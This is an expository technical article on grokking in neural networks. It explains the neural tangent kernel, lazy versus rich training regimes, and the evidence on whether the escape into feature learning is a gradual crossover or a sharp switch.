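# Grokking as a slow escape from the kernel regime into feature learning

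## Grokking, the kernel regime and feature learning

Grokking is generalization that happens long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the known answers on a set of examples. The network generalizes if it also answers correctly on test examples that were not used in training. Usually the training error and test error fall more or less together. In grokking, the training error falls early, but the test error stays high for a long time before it falls too, even though the data and training procedure have not changed.

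One family of explanations divides a grokking run into two stages. At first, the network behaves like a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. That measure is good enough to fit the training examples but wrong for the task. Much later, the network changes the internal features it uses to compute its answers, and the new features generalize. Researchers disagree about how gradual this transition is, and some doubt that the network starts out behaving like a kernel method. An example with two weights covers most of the mathematics needed to follow the dispute.

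### Division modulo 97

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the word "grokking" to machine learning in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Each entry is an equation a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might be addition or division modulo 97, the arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 96. The network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn that 12 comes after 11 only by working it out from other equations.

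The table for division has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, half of which went into the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half, barely changed before step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again, and a rise like that is usually taken as a reason to stop training early.

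The time to generalization depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training set. With plenty of data, the training and test curves nearly coincide and there is almost no grokking.

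Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. But grokking can occur without it. They switched weight decay off in their million-step run to show how late generalization can begin, so a theory that depends on weight decay covers only some cases of grokking.

The grokking delay is the training time between the fall of the training loss and the fall of the test loss. Loss is better than accuracy for measuring this delay, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy is still zero if some wrong answer is slightly more probable each time.

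### Training as a flow

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. The squared loss on training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase in L and η is the learning rate. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the path of the weights becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists mostly work with the flow, which leaves out the effects of finite steps and of adaptive optimizers such as the one Power and colleagues used. These omissions can matter when comparing theory with experiment.

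Weight decay of strength λ adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so it adds −λw to the right-hand side of the flow. This term keeps pulling the weights towards zero even after the network has fitted the training examples.

Now follow the output at some input x while the weights flow. By the chain rule,

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It counts two inputs as similar if the same small change of weights moves both outputs. An error on training example xᵢ corrects the output at x in proportion to that similarity.

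So far nothing is approximate. The catch is that K depends on the weights, which move. Suppose they move so little that a first-order expansion around the initial weights w₀ is good enough:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The right-hand side can be a very complicated function of x, but it is linear in w, so its gradient with respect to w and its NTK stay constant. In the kernel regime, or lazy regime, the network's outputs change during training but its NTK hardly changes. The network is then a linear model on features fixed by its random initial weights. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the features and the NTK adapt to the task.

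### What a fixed kernel can and cannot learn

With a fixed kernel, the vector r of errors on the training examples follows dr/dt = −Kr, where K is now the matrix of similarities between training examples. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt). If every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors decay to zero whatever the labels are, so a lazy network can fit even random labels.

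Kernel regression can fit the training data and still generalize poorly. Among all the functions that fit the data, it picks the one with the smallest norm, and a component along an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to that norm. With few examples, the kernel therefore fits the labels mainly with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues, whether or not the true rule is made of them. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how much of the target is learned. From P examples, the average learned function contains a fraction Pη/(Pη + c) of the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue η (not the learning rate here), where c is a threshold common to all components. A component with a tiny eigenvalue is therefore almost absent from the average learned function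 until P is large enough to make Pη comparable to c.

In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier using the NTK of a two-layer network needed fewer images to tell 0s from 1s than to tell 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for the two tasks, but the 0-or-1 labels had more of their variation in the leading eigenfunctions. This property, called kernel-task alignment, is how much of the target function lies in the directions that are easiest to learn with the initial NTK. When alignment is poor, a lazy network can reach zero training loss and still be useless on new inputs, which is what the long plateau of a grokking run looks like.

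### Why scale freezes the kernel

A network need not be wide to be lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to scale, and their argument is short. To reach its target the output has to travel some distance d. If the slope of the output with respect to the weights is g, the weights have to move about d/g. Over that movement the slope changes by about h·d/g, where h is the curvature of the output in the weights. The slope's relative change is then

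κ = d·h / g².

When κ is much smaller than 1, the network fits its data before its gradients change. This condition is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, since training can be lazy even when κ is large.

Multiplying the output by a constant α, the output scale, multiplies both g and h by α, so κ falls as 1/α as long as d does not grow. A large α also scales up the network's initial output, which can make d grow, so experimenters usually subtract the initial output to make it zero. They also divide the learning rate by α², because the NTK grows as α² and training would otherwise be much faster. Chizat and colleagues proved that, with both adjustments, the weights move by order 1/α over any fixed training time and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearized model's.

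Large initial weights have a similar effect. In many networks, including those with rectified linear units and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^q, where q is the number of layers. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) note in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that scaling the initial weights of such networks is equivalent to scaling the output, with s^q in the role of α. The proviso about d also applies here, and is easier to overlook. If the initial weights are enlarged without adjusting the initial output, d grows as fast as s^q and the argument for laziness no longer holds.

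Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m units, and its output is the sum over them multiplied by 1/√m. Each weight has a gradient of order 1/√m and moves by about that much. Together, the m small movements change the output by an amount of order 1, but the NTK barely changes because it is an average over units that have each barely changed. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width the NTK stays constant during training. This result depends on the scaling factor as well as the width. If the factor is 1/m instead, the guarantee disappears and the features keep moving however wide the network is. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that initialization scale, learning rate and width jointly determine which regime an infinitely wide network is in.

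### An example with two weights

Take the model f = u² − v², a one-dimensional case of the one that Woodworth and colleagues analysed. Start with u = v = s, so that the output is 0, and set the target to 1. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and the gradient flow is

du/dt = 2(1 − f)u,  dv/dt = −2(1 − f)v.

One weight grows at exactly the relative rate at which the other shrinks, so their product never changes: uv = s² throughout. Training stops when u² − v² = 1. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², at that point

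u² + v² = √(1 + 4s⁴).

The gradient of f is (2u, −2v), so the NTK is 4(u² + v²). It starts at 8s² and ends at 4√(1 + 4s⁴). The ratio κ for this model is 1/(4s²).

| | s = 10 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.0025 | 25 |
| u, start → end | 10 → 10.025 | 0.1 → 1.00005 |
| v, start → end | 10 → 9.975 | 0.1 → 0.01 |
| NTK, start → end | 800 → 800.01 | 0.08 → 4.0008 |
| u that the linearized model predicts | 10.025 | 2.6 |

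At s = 10, the weight u changes by only 0.25%, the NTK barely changes, and the linearized model predicts the final weights almost exactly. The linearized model's prediction is far off at s = 0.1, where u grows tenfold and the NTK grows fiftyfold. Both runs end with the same output and zero loss, so training loss alone can't distinguish them.

A change of variables makes the effect of the large start easier to see. With a = u + v and b = u − v, the model becomes f = ab, a minimal two-layer network in which a is the feature and b is the readout, the final layer that turns features into outputs. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, solve models of this kind and trace laziness to imbalance between layers. At s = 10, the run starts from a = 20 and b = 0. The feature stays at 20 while the readout rises to 0.05, so training is lazy and amounts to linear regression on a fixed feature. At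 s = 0.1, a goes from 0.2 to 1.01 and b from 0 to 0.99, so both layers learn. Large weights alone do not guarantee laziness. Nam and colleagues cite results on linear networks in which balanced layers give nonlinear dynamics even from a large start.

The example has no test set, and its NTK is a single number, which can grow but cannot favor one direction over another. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes kernel rescaling, in which only the kernel's overall size changes, from kernel adaptation, in which the kernel changes direction in response to the data. Only adaptation can fix poor kernel-task alignment, and demonstrating adaptation requires a version of the model with many coordinates.

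### The account in question

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a grokking network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits its training set imperfectly, much as kernel regression with its initial NTK would. Because that kernel suits the task badly, the test loss stays high or even rises. As training continues, the linear approximation slowly fails, the features align with the task, and the test loss falls. They name three conditions for grokking: the leading eigenvectors of the initial NTK must be misaligned with the labels, the training set must be large enough to allow generalization but not so large that test loss tracks training loss, and the network must start in the kernel regime. When these hold, the output scale α sets the length of the delay. Their main evidence is a polynomial regression model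 that groks under plain gradient descent without weight decay.

In the two-weight example, the run at s = 10 never leaves the kernel regime, because the flow stops once the loss is zero. A slow escape requires something to keep the weights moving after the fit looks good, which may be a small remaining training error, as in Kumar and colleagues' model, or weight decay. With weight decay, the product uv is no longer constant and shrinks as s²e^(−2λt). For s = 10 and λ = 0.001, the model fits its target by about t = 0.01, but the NTK takes until about t = 2,600 to fall from 800 to 6. The weights finish close to u = 1 and v = 0, roughly where training from the small start went directly. The time to escape grows in proportion to 1/λ but only logarithmically in s.

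*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews five theories based on this pattern. They differ on what drives the change and how abrupt it is. Other researchers dispute the first stage. For example, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that features were already changing well before test performance improved.

### Crossovers and transitions

Papers on grokking often use "phase transition" for any curve that looks steep, but the term has a stricter meaning in physics. A sharp transition is any change that becomes abrupt in a stated limit, such as infinite width or vanishing weight decay. A phase transition is a sharp transition in which the change is collective and the limit is infinite system size. For example, the change when water freezes is perfectly abrupt only in the limit of infinitely many molecules, and is slightly rounded in any finite sample. A crossover stays smooth even in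 the limit. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a steep curve from a system of one size is no evidence either way, because a crossover can also be steep. The test is whether the curve keeps getting steeper as the size increases.

To test this, a researcher needs to plot an order parameter, which is a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other, as magnetization is for a magnet. Test accuracy could serve if nothing better is available, but it is the thing to be explained, and its threshold can make smooth improvement look like a jump. Zhao recommends a statistic tied to the mechanism, such as how strongly the internal features align with the periodic waves used to solve modular addition.

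Whether a transition is sharp also depends on the variable on the horizontal axis. This can be time or a control parameter, which the experimenter sets before the run, such as s, α, λ or the share of the table used for training. A system can change smoothly with one and sharply with the other. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the final NTK divided by the initial NTK is √(1 + 4s⁴)/(2s²), a smooth function of s that bends gently around s = 0.7, so varying s gives only a crossover between the rich and the kernel regime. But for a fixed small s, the output stays near 0 until about t = ½ ln(1/s), then climbs from 10% to 90% of its target in a time of about 1.1, however small s is. If time is measured in units of ln(1/s), the climb becomes a vertical step as s goes to zero.

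Evidence about the effect of training set size therefore does not carry over to changes during training, or vice versa. Bi and colleagues vary the fraction of the addition table in the training set and measure their order parameter at the end of training. A sharp boundary separates the fractions that lead to one kind of final network from those that lead to another. This does not show whether any single network changes suddenly or gradually as it goes from memorizing to generalizing.

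## The case for a gradual crossover

The case for a gradual change rests mainly on Kumar and colleagues' polynomial regression model. The model is a two-layer network whose output depends on its weights only through one vector and one matrix, so one can measure how much of the target the network has learned at every training step.

### The polynomial model

Each input x is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/D. The target is

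y(x) = ½(β\*·x)²,

where β\* is a fixed vector. Give it length √D, so that β\*·x is typically around 1. To predict y on new inputs, the network has to find the direction of β\* among D dimensions. Its output is

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

where N is the number of hidden units, wᵢ are the weights of unit i and α is the output scale. Only the hidden weights train. The readout weights stay at 1, because Kumar and colleagues found that the same mechanism operates when the readout trains too. The constant ε sets how curved the activation function φ is. Since the target is purely quadratic, a network with a small ε starts with features that are mostly of the wrong kind.

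Two averages over the hidden units contain everything that matters for the output. One is the mean weight vector w̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ, and the other is the second moment M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, a D × D matrix that records which directions the weights favor. Putting φ into the sum gives

f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

So w̄ determines the linear part of the output and M the quadratic part. The network equals the target exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = β\*β\*ᵀ/(αε), so every weight vector lies along β\* and the vectors average to zero.

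The same two averages determine the NTK. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of f with respect to wᵢ is (1 + ε wᵢ·x)x, and averaging the products of these gradients gives

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)[1 + ε w̄·(x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′].

Feature learning in this model is a change in M, and any such change directly changes the kernel. In a wide network with random initial weights, w̄ = 0 and M is the identity matrix, so the initial kernel is x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

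### What the initial kernel can learn

A function is an eigenfunction of the kernel if multiplying it by K(x, x′) and averaging over x gives the same function of x′ times a constant, its eigenvalue. For the linear function xᵢ, only the x·x′ term contributes, because the other term gives products of an odd number of Gaussian factors, which average to zero. The result is x′ᵢ/D, so linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D.

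For a product xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates, only ε²(x·x′)² contributes. Its average contains the terms x′ₖx′ₗ⟨xₖxₗxᵢxⱼ⟩, which vanish unless k and l match i and j. They can match in two orders, each contributing 1/D², so the eigenvalue is 2ε²/D². The ε is squared because the kernel is a product of two gradients, each containing one factor of ε.

The squared length |x|² is an exception among the quadratic functions. Many more terms survive in its average, and its eigenvalue is (ε²/D)(1 + 2/D), much larger than the rest. (In one line of their appendix Kumar and colleagues print this without the ε², which their preceding line includes.) The target contains some of this easy function:

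y = ½[(β\*·x)² − |x|²] + ½|x|².

In high dimensions |x|² is always close to 1, so learning the last term amounts to learning the target's average value. Only the bracketed term depends on the direction of β\*, and it has the small eigenvalue 2ε²/D².

With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, linear functions have eigenvalue 0.01, and the bracket has eigenvalue 2 × 0.25/10,000 = 0.00005. Kernel regression learns a component once the number of examples P is comparable to one divided by its eigenvalue, so it needs about 100 examples for linear functions and about 20,000 for the part of the target that matters. The scaling estimate of 20,000 is too high for this kernel, which has only 100 linear and 5,050 quadratic features, so 5,150 noiseless examples would be enough to determine every coefficient.

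With fewer examples, the kernel fits the training set, but the examples don't determine the rest of the function. From 500 examples it can determine only 500 combinations of its features. Nearly 100 of those go to linear functions, which leaves about 400 for 5,050 quadratic ones, so on average the kernel recovers about 8% of the bracket. A network that learns features needs to find only the 100 numbers in β\*. According to the theory that Kumar and colleagues draw on, this takes on the order of D examples, or D log D in some analyses.

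*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) reports the same gap for a target with a quadratic part and a part of higher degree. Theory predicts that kernel regression returns the zero function with fewer than about D² examples, and then learns only the quadratic part until P is much larger. In the experiments, a model using the NTK and one using random features both learned only the quadratic part, while a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learned the whole target.

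Grokking needs a data set of intermediate size. With far fewer than D examples, the training set contains too little information to recover β\* at any stage of training. When the number of examples, P, is very large, training loss and test loss fall together, because a network can't fit that many examples without also getting new ones right. At intermediate sizes, the examples are enough to identify β\*, but the network can't learn it with the initial kernel, so it generalizes only after M changes.

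### Three sources of test error

Because the inputs are Gaussian, the mean squared error on new inputs splits exactly into three terms:

| Name | Term | What makes it zero |
|---|---|---|
| Variance error | ¼(\|β\*\|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² | Weights of the right overall size |
| Misalignment error | ‖αεM − β\*β\*ᵀ‖²/(2D²) | Weights along β\* |
| Power in linear modes | α²\|w̄\|²/D | No linear part in the output |

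Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the experimenter subtracts the network's initial output, as Kumar and colleagues did, the formula still holds with w̄ and M replaced by their changes since initialization.

Power in linear modes causes the early rise in test loss. Linear functions have the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent first fits the labels with a linear function of the input. The target has no linear part, so this function overfits by capturing only chance correlations in the sample. With D = 100 and P = 500, a least-squares linear fit would remove about a fifth of the variance of the training labels while raising the error on new inputs by about a quarter.

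Variance error depends only on the trace of M, so it can shrink without the weights turning towards β\*, but misalignment error can't. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a test loss of 0.75, of which 0.25 is variance error and 0.5 is misalignment error, so most of the loss remains until the weights turn. In the run that Kumar and colleagues decompose, the weights start to turn after about 1,000–2,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Misalignment error then falls, the linear part of the output shrinks, and the test loss comes down.

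Training error disappears slowly in this model. A linear function has D coefficients, so it can't match more than D arbitrary labels, and the initial kernel fits the remaining error slowly because its quadratic eigenvalues are small. While that error persists, it keeps moving the weights and changing M.

### Varying the output scale and the alignment

Kumar and colleagues varied α and set the learning rate to η₀/α², where η₀ is a fixed base rate. At small α, the test loss falls with the training loss and there is no grokking. As α increases, the delay between the drop in training loss and the drop in test loss grows continuously, and the final test loss rises. In the limit of infinite α, the network performs kernel regression with its initial NTK and never learns the direction of β\*.

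The formula for M shows why α has this effect. With the initial output subtracted, the network equals the target when M has grown along β\* from 1 to 1 + D/(αε). For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, M must grow by a factor of 201 at α = 1, 21 at α = 10 and only 1.2 at α = 1,000. The kernel therefore has to change enormously at α = 1 but very little at α = 1,000. With α that large, many other functions that fit the training data are just as close to the starting weights, and gradient descent ends at the one that the initial kernel favors.

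The speed of the change also depends on α. Under the matched learning rate, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α in a given time, so a tenfold increase in α slows the early drift of the features about tenfold without changing the speed of the early fit. This argument is rough and covers only the start of training, because the drift also depends on the remaining training error. It does not single out a particular value of α.

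Varying ε changes how badly the initial kernel suits the task. With a large ε, the test loss falls almost immediately, while with a small ε it stays high for longer but ends up lower, so a network with worse initial features can finish with better ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that a lazy network must move its weights a squared distance of about yᵀK⁻¹y to fit the training labels, where y is the vector of labels and K is the kernel matrix on the training set. This distance is large when the labels lie in directions where K has small eigenvalues. A linear approximation fails if the weights move far enough, so a kernel that suits the task very badly eventually pushes the network out of the kernel regime. Across the grid of α and ε, the delay was longest for networks that were both lazy and poorly aligned.

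Other ways of making the network lazier give the same pattern. Runs with equal s²α, where s is the initialization scale, end with similar test losses and similar relative movement of the weights. Shrinking the labels has the same effect as enlarging the output. Nam and colleagues explain these equivalences with a solvable linear model, in which the ratio of the initial weights to the strength of the target determines how lazy training is. On this view, a large initial weight norm causes grokking because it makes the network nearly linear in its weights, and one could produce the same delay without changing the norm.

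### Varying the data and the labels

The predicted window in data size appears in three runs of the polynomial model. With P = 50, the network fitted its training set but did worse than random guessing on new inputs. According to the decomposition, it failed because the power in linear modes never went away. With P = 120, that power rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With P = 500, the power stayed low and the network generalized without a delay.

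Varying ε changes the activation function as well as the alignment, so Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only the labels and kept the network and inputs fixed. They computed the initial NTK matrix of a Gaussian data set, sorted its eigenvectors by decreasing eigenvalue, and used one eigenvector at a time as the labels. With the 1st eigenvector, which gives the labels best aligned with the kernel, training and test loss fell together. The network grokked with the 70th and never generalized from the available data with the 100th.

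More data moved these boundaries. For any fixed position in the list, a large enough training set made the network generalize, and a still larger one removed the delay. If the position moved down the list as fast as the data set grew, adding data did not help. Kumar and colleagues also added a small component of the final weights to the polynomial model's initial weights, which improves the alignment without changing the labels. The early rise in test loss then disappeared.

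These experiments support the claim that kernel-task alignment matters, and the one with eigenvector labels is the strongest because it changes little besides the alignment. They are weaker evidence about whether the change is gradual, because three data sizes or three eigenvectors are enough to find three kinds of behavior but not to show how one turns into another.

### Grokking while the weight norm rises

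When this work appeared, the leading explanations of grokking involved shrinking weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had argued in 2022 that generalizing solutions have smaller weight norms than memorizing ones, so a network that starts with large weights generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and that weight decay gradually favors the generalizing circuit because that circuit produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

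Kumar and colleagues responded with a network that groks while its weight norm rises. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and learns addition modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 possible pairs, using squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Other prime moduli between 13 and 31 gave the same curves for weight norm and test accuracy. The norm also rises in the polynomial model.

The delay is much shorter than in Power and colleagues' well-known result. In one run of this kind, training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 epochs and the network generalized at around 3,000–4,000. But one clear case is enough to show that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. The result directly conflicts with the claim that a network has to reduce its weight norm to generalize. It is weaker evidence against the idea that generalizing circuits are more efficient, because that idea compares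 circuits with the same training loss, and here the training loss kept falling between memorization and generalization. Weight decay could still be the main cause of late generalization in networks that use it.

This left the role of the norm unclear for some time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unsettled. By then, Golechha had also reported grokking on images and film reviews with a rising norm and no weight decay, and Notsawo and colleagues had found that the norm often grows while a network generalizes.

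Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested causation by controlling the norm directly. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition with weight decay and recorded the norm at which each one generalized. For a given task size and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% as they changed the fraction of the data used for training. They then repeated the training but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks generalized at every norm tested in the main range, ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, so the usual norm is not a strict threshold within that range. But the time they took grew as about e^(7.5ρ), so holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights just once changed the time by at most about 15%, because the optimizer soon restored the norm.

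So the norm can control when a network generalizes even if the network doesn't have to reach a particular norm. That fits the lazy-to-rich account fairly well, especially as the effect changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales activations inside the network, which weakens the link between weight size and output size. But they tracked the norm and the periodic structure of the embeddings, not the NTK, so their experiment does not show that a larger norm delays grokking by making training lazier.

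### No critical output scale

In Kumar and colleagues' sweep over α, the delay shrank gradually until the test curve merged with the training curve. If a critical value of α separated networks that grok from networks that don't, the delay might instead jump, or grow without limit as α approached some finite value, but they saw neither. They report that α also controlled the delay continuously on handwritten digits, in networks that imitate another network, and in a transformer, although that transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training.

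Work on other hyperparameters and tasks has produced similar curves. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) found that the delay varies almost linearly with the initialization scale. The exponential law of Truong and colleagues is steep but smooth over the range they fitted. In their experiments, networks held at a high norm seemed unable to grok within a fixed number of training steps, but they did grok when trained for longer. The boundary in a plot that divides settings into "groks" and "does not grok" may therefore reflect only when the experimenter stopped training.

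A smooth sweep at one system size can't rule out a step in the limit of infinite D. Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this gap in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*. They took the same polynomial model and let D and P go to infinity with the ratio P/D fixed, using dynamical mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces a huge number of interacting weights with a few typical ones and their statistics. To leading order, the gap between test and training loss at time t is

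L_test − L_train ≈ (2α/N)(D/P) × (an integral over the training history up to t).

The integral accounts for how each past weight update affects the current weights, and the gap also depends on α and ε through it. The gap vanishes as P/D goes to infinity, as it should, because a network trained on unlimited data has nothing to overfit. It also vanishes smoothly as α goes to zero, with no special value of α. The full theory matched simulations of networks with two hidden units and D = 3,500, with P/D between 15 and 30 and α between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹.

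This is better evidence for a crossover in α than the original sweep, since it concerns an infinite system. But the formula gives the size of the gap in loss, not the length of the grokking delay. It is also an expansion around infinite P/D, where grokking disappears, so it could easily miss a threshold at a smaller ratio. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they derive no sharp condition on the training time or the amount of data for a network to go from memorizing to grokking.

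The output scale α is also an imperfect measure of laziness outside this model. *Why Do You Grok?* calls it "a rough proxy" for the rate of feature learning in modular addition, though it considers the lazy-to-rich account the most promising explanation of grokking. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that the learning rate η₀/α² makes runs comparable only for squared loss and plain gradient descent, and that α is confounded with learning rate and weight decay in their transformers. A smooth sweep over α in those transformers may therefore not be a sweep over laziness.

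### A threshold in the amount of data

A critical value does appear when the amount of data varies instead of α. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied two-layer networks in the limit where the number of examples P and the dimension D both go to infinity with P/D fixed. In one case, which is very close to the polynomial model, the target is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction, and the network is a single unit with a smooth activation function, GeLU. They predict that gradient descent from random weights finds the hidden direction only if P/D is above about 6.0. Success rates in simulations with D from 1,000 to 4,000 agreed well with this prediction.

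The threshold comes from the curvature of the training loss. Gradient descent first reduces the loss along steep directions, which contain no information about the hidden direction. Once the slope is small, further progress depends on whether the loss curves downwards along some direction partly aligned with the hidden one. Such a direction exists only above the threshold, where the weights eventually move along it. Montanari and Wang proved the claim about curvature, but the link from curvature to the later behaviour of gradient descent is a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

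They observed grokking only above the threshold. In a run with D = 5,000 and P/D = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value, and the unit aligned with the hidden direction later. The delay grows as P/D falls towards 6.0, because the downward curvature that drives the escape becomes harder to distinguish from the rest of the spectrum. So the lower edge of the data window that Kumar and colleagues found by trial may well be sharp in large systems, although the value 6.0 is specific to this unit and loss function. The sharp boundary that Bi and colleagues found on modular addition is also in the amount of data.

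The delay can still vary smoothly with α when P/D is fixed above the threshold. However, if P/D falls below the threshold at fixed α, the network never generalizes. The gradual account is therefore well supported for the output scale α in the polynomial model, but it doesn't extend to every control parameter.

The gradual crossover may not extend to training with weight decay either. The polynomial runs don't use weight decay, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without it the move from the lazy to the rich regime tends to happen much later and less sharply. Part of the smoothness could therefore come from studying grokking in its slowest form, where the features change only in response to a shrinking training error.

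## The case for a sharp switch in the training dynamics

With a small amount of weight decay, a network can switch abruptly from behaving like a kernel method to learning features. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved this for a class of networks in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. An implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data. In their account, training has one such bias early and another late, and the network groks if only the late one suits the task.

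### The two theorems

The theorems apply to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the output by c^q for some fixed q. The two-weight model u² − v² is an example, with q = 2. Training starts from weights sω, where s is large and ω is a fixed vector that makes the initial output zero on every input. The weights then follow gradient flow with weight decay λ. Both theorems hold in the limit where s goes to infinity and λ shrinks as some power of 1/s.

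For regression with squared loss, choose any constant c between 0 and 1, however small. With natural logarithms, Lyu and colleagues proved two things:

- At time (1 − c)(log s)/λ, the network's output on every input approaches the output of kernel regression with the initial NTK.
- At some moment between (log s)/λ and (1 + c)(log s)/λ, the weights come close to a stationary point of a different problem, which is to fit every training example with the smallest possible weight norm ‖w‖.

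Kernel regression fits the training data with the smallest movement away from the starting weights, while the solution to the late problem fits it with the smallest weights.

The theorems for classification have the same form. Labels are +1 or −1, and the margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(w, xᵢ) over the training set, which is positive when the network classifies every example correctly. Early on, the network acts as a support vector machine on the fixed features ∇f(ω, x), which is the linear classifier on those features with the largest margin for its norm. Later it comes close to a stationary point of the problem of maximizing the network's own margin for a given weight norm. In both settings, the initial features must be rich enough to fit the training set, a mild condition when the network has more weights than examples.

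### Weights that shrink without turning

Weight decay on its own would shrink the weights as s·e^(−λt)ω, changing their size but not their direction. Call the shrinking factor ρ = s·e^(−λt), and write the actual weights as ρ(ω + δ), where δ is the deviation that comes from fitting the data. The output at ω is zero, so homogeneity and a first-order expansion give

f(w, x) = ρ^q f(ω + δ, x) ≈ ρ^q ∇f(ω, x) · δ.

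The network needs a δ of only about 1/ρ^q to produce outputs of around 1. At the start of a run with s = 100 and q = 2, that is about 1/10,000. The network can therefore fit its training set almost immediately as a linear model on fixed features, while the direction of its weights barely moves.

As ρ shrinks, δ must grow as e^(qλt) to keep the outputs fixed. Once ρ = s·e^(−λt) is close to 1, around t = (log s)/λ, δ is no longer small and the linear approximation fails. The ratio κ = d·h/g², which measures how much the gradients change before the network fits its data, gives the same answer. The slope g is proportional to ρ^(q−1) and the curvature h to ρ^(q−2), so κ is proportional to 1/ρ^q and also grows as e^(qλt). A single run with weight decay therefore passes through the range of scales that an experimenter would otherwise cover by choosing smaller and smaller values of s.

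This kernel regime is unusual because the norm of the weights falls by a factor of about s before the regime ends. In the results of Jacot and colleagues and of Chizat and colleagues, the weights, and so their norm, stay close to their initial values. Hu, one of the paper's authors, presents this fall in the norm as the main novelty of the proof in the 2024 talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking*. The NTK also shrinks, in proportion to ρ^(2(q−1)), which is a factor of 10,000 for s = 100 and q = 2. It keeps its shape because all its entries shrink in proportion, so the network is still biased toward the same functions as at the start.

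In classification the kernel regime ends slightly earlier. The exponential loss that the proof uses never reaches zero, so the outputs grow well beyond 1, and larger outputs need a larger δ. The conference poster by Lyu and colleagues puts the end of the regime at a norm of about (log(1/λ))^(1/q). For λ = 0.001 and q = 2, that norm is about 2.6 instead of 1, so the switch happens nearly 1,000 units of time earlier, ignoring constants. The correction grows much more slowly than log s, so it disappears from the limit.

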